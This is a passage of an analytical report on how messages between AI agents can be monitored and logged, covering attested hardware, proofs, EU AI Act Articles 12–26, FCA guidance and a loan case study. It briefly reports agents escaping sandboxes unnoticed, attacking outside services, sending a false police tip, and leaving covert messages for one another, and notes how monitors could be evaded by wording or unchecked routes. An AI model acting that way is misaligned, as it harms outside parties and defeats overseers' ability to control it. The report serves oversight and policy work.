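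These attacks did not target Apple's chips. But Apple makes both the chips and the software for Private Cloud Compute, so a user who doubts Apple's honesty still has to trust its hardware. If separate companies supplied a monitor's software, chips and data centre, the monitor would be harder to fake, because more than one company might have to cooperate.

### What each check could establish about an agent

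The table gives one statement that each method might support about the sub-agent in the pump example.

| Statement | Method | What the overseer must trust | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This file matches nothing on the list" | Client-side scanning | The scanner on the laptop | The agent has altered the file so that it no longer matches |
| "This request goes to an approved service" | Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | The service passes the message on to someone else |
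| "This monitor read the message and raised no alarm" | Attested secure hardware | The chip, its manufacturer and whoever has the machine | The monitor has missed something |

A proof shows only that a message follows the written rule. The agent could leak the customer list through the wording of its questions, even if every question passed a rule against including customers' names. With an AI monitor, the proof shows only that a particular program ran and gave a particular answer, not that the answer was correct. Each time Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's simulated sandbox unnoticed, an attested statement that the monitor had raised no alarm would have been true.

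The overseer also needs to know that every message went through the check. An agent could supply a valid proof for one request and send a second, unchecked request by another route. A gateway outside the agent's control could block any message without a proof or attestation, but only on the channels it covers.

Even complete coverage would not help if the rule approved the wrong service. OpenAI's test agents left messages for one another in the package store, which was an approved service, so a proof that each request went to an approved service would have been valid for every one of those messages.

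## What laws and proposals require of AI agents

Existing rules require simpler measures than cryptographic proofs, mainly logs and people who can supervise an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires both. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls it the most consequential AI regulation worldwide. The EU drafted the Act before agents came into wide use, and its logging rules do not mention messages between agents. Britain's financial regulator addresses agents directly but relies on older rules. Most of the other proposals from 2026 are not binding.

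### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The Act divides responsibility among several companies. If a software firm builds a loan-assessment agent on OpenAI's model and sells it to a bank, the firm is the system provider, OpenAI is the model provider, and the bank is the operator, which the Act calls the "deployer". A bank that builds its own agent is both system provider and operator. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing differences in what these companies know about the system.

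*Article 12*, *Article 14*, *Article 26* and Article 19 contain the main duties on logs and oversight. The European Commission publishes the official text of the first three, and the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces Article 19.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | System provider | Design the system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
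| 19 | System provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Operator | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Banks and other financial institutions must store the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

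These duties cover only high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent can be high-risk if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The list includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. It doesn't include buying pumps or ordinary software development, so the Act would not require logs from the manufacturer's price-checking agent or from most uses of Codex.

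Nobody has to comply with the four articles yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the compliance date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the articles.

A system already in use on the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could install a credit agent in November 2027 and run it for years without the logs required of newer systems. Putting a new model into the agent might end the exemption, if that counts as a significant change.

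An agent's behaviour can also drift during use without anyone redesigning it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace this drift. It advises system providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions. This inventory could also serve as a list of communication channels, but the posts on the German wiki showed that it would have to cover everything the agent can do, not only what it is permitted to do.

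### Whether messages between agents belong in the log

Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to monitoring by the provider after the sale, and to monitoring by the operator during use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

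An instruction from one agent to another could easily be relevant. If a main agent tells a sub-agent to skip an identity check, that instruction creates the risk, and a log that omitted it would not show what went wrong. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems support this reading. They treat a main agent and the sub-agents it coordinates towards a high-risk decision as one system, which would make the messages between them part of that system's operation. But as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, the draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

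A company could argue that it only needs to record each message's sender, recipient and time, because Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". None of the three articles on logs requires readable text, so an operator whose agents exchange encrypted instructions, as in Codex, could claim to comply by storing strings it can't read. This is harder to defend under Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing the system can monitor it and deal with anomalies, though only "as appropriate and proportionate".

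The more convincing reading is that the log must contain the text of any instruction that can change a decision about a person, because otherwise nobody could trace a bad decision to its cause. The Commission could settle the question in the guidelines on Articles 12, 14 and 26 that the amended Act tasks it with writing.

The phrase "under their control" leaves a larger gap, because neither the software firm nor the bank has to keep a readable copy of an instruction if only OpenAI holds one. Neither retention article covers OpenAI, because it is only the model provider. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the system provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the system provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A software firm could use this duty to insist on readable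 instructions. The duty does not apply to suppliers of free, open-source tools, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

The amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Office can order companies under its supervision to give it access to their AI systems, explain how those systems work and retain any data it considers necessary. It can fine companies that refuse. But a retention order cannot recover messages that nobody saved, so the Office would have to learn of a problem early.

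### Guidance in Britain and Australia

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. It is addressed to technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, rather than only give information. Firms have to work out which of these activities need authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, and others may need it as they develop.

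This guidance does not create separate rules for AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray reported in June that the FCA did not intend to introduce any, and that the FCA expected firms to manage AI under existing rules and to have evidence of how they do so. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use agents. A manager who has to account for an agent's payment will want a record of what the agent was told, even if no rule requires one.

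The American record-keeping rule for brokers, which is already in force, requires a copy of each business communication. This is stricter than the AI Act, which requires a record of relevant events. The rule was written for people, but its wording probably also covers messages that a broker's AI agent sends about a trade.

The Australian government funded the framework by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, but the framework is not binding and makes no policy recommendations. It sorts systems of agents into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent; in the second, several organisations share agreed rules; and in the third, there is no central authority. These tiers are useful to a legislator because a duty to log "the system" has a clear meaning only in the first. The framework also identifies who could act on each risk and describes the gap where no existing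 body could.

### Proposals to keep AI open to scrutiny

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI must not be made more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. They open with incidents from 2026, starting with the attack on Hugging Face. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of another company's testing environment and hacked several businesses.

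Their title links monitoring to accountability, and the false tip shows why. Police who receive such a tip need to know whether a user asked for it, a developer's instructions caused it, or the agent produced it for some other reason, because each answer points to a different person or company. A legislature could avoid part of this problem by making companies pay for any harm their agents cause, whatever the reason. Victims could then be compensated without anyone reading the agents' messages, but victims would still have to find out whose agent caused the harm, and the company would still need to know the cause to prevent it from happening again.

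Taken literally, the principle could also rule out most new models. It would ban any loss of scrutiny, and OpenAI's research suggests that ordinary progress in predicting text makes models harder to monitor. A workable law would have to set an acceptable limit on that loss, and researchers would need an agreed way to measure it.

Some of that work appears in a report that AISI published in May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. It draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, along with a review of published research. It examines five sources of evidence about a model:

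- how the model behaves
- the reasoning it writes out
- its internal calculations
- the way it stores memories
- training that encourages it to be honest

For each, the report describes which properties overseers rely on, how those properties could weaken and what developers could do to preserve them. It concludes that the properties will probably weaken unless someone intervenes. Interviews can show only what experts expect, but AISI's December results on reasoning without written steps have since confirmed that at least one of the properties is weakening.

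Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in these properties, design models so that oversight remains possible, and invest in newer methods as a fallback. These recommendations are voluntary, as is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which also calls for reports on monitorability.

Requiring agents to write to each other in human language would be one way to apply the second recommendation to groups. The rule would bar providers from letting agents exchange internal numbers and would discourage private shorthand. Developers know how to train agents to use human language, as Lewis and colleagues showed with their bargaining programs.

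The rule would need a careful definition, because agents legitimately send each other code, tables and pictures. The first message on the main board behind the Hugging Face attack consisted mostly of English words, but an outsider would have needed an explanation to understand it. A better test might be whether a trusted outside model can use a message as well as its intended recipient can, a comparison that Anwar and colleagues developed. This test could also catch some hidden messages, which a list of permitted languages would not.

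In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) propose that the industry adopt a shared format for agents' records, covering which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. Until that exists, they say, companies should log and monitor most heavily where an agent could do the most harm. An agent that checks loan applications for compliance would be monitored more closely than one that summarises meetings.

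Ranking agents by their job is sensible, but the job is a poor guide to risk if an agent can also write to a shared file store. A meeting summariser with that access could pass stolen passwords to other agents. Companies should therefore also rank agents by everything they can access.

### Methods the rules would need

The table sets out what an overseer would have to do to apply each rule or proposal to agents' messages.

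| Rule or proposal | Does it bind? | Method needed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Endpoint logs |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from the same dates | Endpoint logs that people can read during use, and a way to stop the agent |
| AI Office orders for data and access | Yes, for companies it supervises | Existing logs, or the key holder's help if the logs are encrypted |
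| FCA expectations | Through existing financial rules | Endpoint logs, with restricted channels for payments |
| Openness to scrutiny (O'Keefe and Winter) | No | Tests of how well people can monitor a model, with endpoint logs as evidence |
| *Loss of Oversight* | No | Tests by developers, who have access to the model's reasoning and internals |
| Messages in human language | No | Restricted channels, with endpoint logs to check compliance |
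| Shared record format (Srikumar and Nguyen) | No | Endpoint logs and metadata records |
| Australian framework (Reid and colleagues) | No | Endpoint logs within one organisation, agreed records between several, restricted channels on the open web |

None of these laws or proposals requires a company to decrypt traffic in transit or deposit its keys with a third party, as long as one endpoint keeps a readable copy. If no endpoint kept one, companies would face pressure to use riskier methods. For example, a regulator given a log of encrypted instructions might ask for the keys. Proofs would be useful mainly if a company had to show that its agents followed a rule but had good reason not to reveal their messages.

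### Cost, privacy, secrets and power

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that it would become impractical to store and process every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents.

Storage is probably the smaller part of this problem. If each exchange added 10 kilobytes of new text, a fleet of agents making 5 million exchanges a day, like the one in the key escrow example, would produce 6.25 terabytes over the 125 working days in six months. Storing that would cost about $125 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. If the log instead repeated the whole conversation at every step, each exchange might take 400 kilobytes and storage would cost $5,000 a month, so recording each message only once could save a lot of money.

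Reading the records costs more. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's filters for forbidden content originally added 23% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. People still have to judge the remaining alerts, and deciding whether an agent treated a client unfairly takes someone who knows banking.

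Srikumar and Nguyen also mention sampling, which network engineers use to measure traffic volume by recording one packet in every thousand. Sampling would be a bad way to log agents' messages, because at that rate any single message, such as the one that shared the Hugging Face credentials, would have a 99.9% chance of going unrecorded. A company can save money more safely by recording every message and reading only a sample.

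A rule requiring agents to communicate in human language would prevent them from using faster formats, such as the direct exchange of internal numbers. Few companies would notice that loss today. If the advantage of these formats grew, companies that followed a voluntary rule would fall behind those that ignored it, which is an argument for making the rule binding.

Another objection is privacy, since a log of a personal agent's messages might contain its owner's medical appointments, debts and family quarrels. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act does not deal adequately with agents that carry personal data from one part of life to another. Srikumar and Nguyen want the shared format to limit what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it. This would be better than leaving each company to decide, though a strict limit could remove the detail an investigator needs.

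Companies will also want to protect trade secrets. A bank's instructions to its agents could reveal how it decides on loans, and a model provider may fear that rivals will train on its agents' instructions. The amended AI Act takes account of business secrets when one company asks to see the AI Office's file on a case. It does not address the more common situation in which an operator wants to read messages that its model provider considers secret.

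Access to agents' messages also gives power to whoever has it. If only the model provider can read them, its customers depend on it for evidence about their own agents, including evidence that the provider was at fault. Governments gain power too. When the AI Office wants to inspect a company's premises and national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether it is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision. The Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, but a later law could remove that limit, much as a government could have widened Apple's list of forbidden pictures.

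### A bank's agent and a supplier's agent

Article 26 requires operators to keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Suppose a bank in the EU builds an agent to assess loan applications, which makes the agent a high-risk system. To check an applicant's income, the bank's agent asks a data supplier's agent, which sends a sub-agent to search payroll records. The sub-agent opens the file of another person with the same name and reports an income of €18,000 instead of €48,000. The bank refuses the loan, and eight months later the applicant complains.

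| Record | Who has it | Does Article 26 require them to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank agent's question and the supplier agent's answer | The bank | Yes, with its financial records |
| The supplier's copy of the same messages | The supplier | Only if its own agent is high-risk |
| The main agent's instruction to the sub-agent | The supplier, or only its model provider if the instruction is encrypted | Only if the supplier's agent is high-risk and the log is under its control |
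| The payroll file that the sub-agent opened | The supplier | Only if the agent is high-risk and the log includes the file |

The bank can show that it received the €18,000 figure but not where the mistake came from. The supplier can argue that its agent only looks up facts and that the bank does the credit assessment, so the agent is not high-risk and needs no logs. Even if that argument fails, the six-month minimum for keeping logs may have run out two months before the complaint.

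The written agreement under Article 25 might help, because the supplier provides a service that the bank's system uses. But the agreement needs to cover only what the bank needs to meet its own duties under the Act, and the supplier could argue that the bank can meet them without the supplier's internal instructions. If the bank had bought its agent from a software firm, that firm would be the system provider, and the bank might not be a party to the agreement. If the bank's agent had found the supplier's agent on the open web by itself, there might be no agreement.

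The two firms' records of their exchange could also conflict. If the supplier's log shows an answer of €48,000 and the other firm's log shows a different one, the applicant can't tell which is wrong. A signed message, as in Chapman's design, would settle this, but none of the four articles requires one. They also don't require the two firms to use a common reference number, and without one an investigator may struggle to match the firms' records.

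The gap is wider if the bank's agent is buying office furniture. That is not a high-risk use, so the Act does not require either firm to log anything, even if the agents agree on a fraudulent price.

The bank could close most of these gaps by contract. The contract would require both firms to sign their messages, give each transaction a shared number, and keep readable records of it, including instructions to sub-agents, for the same length of time. A British bank would have a strong reason to insist on these terms, since the FCA holds the bank and its managers responsible even when the missing record belongs to another firm. A large bank could probably get them, but a small lender that depends on one dominant data supplier might have to accept whatever records the supplier keeps.
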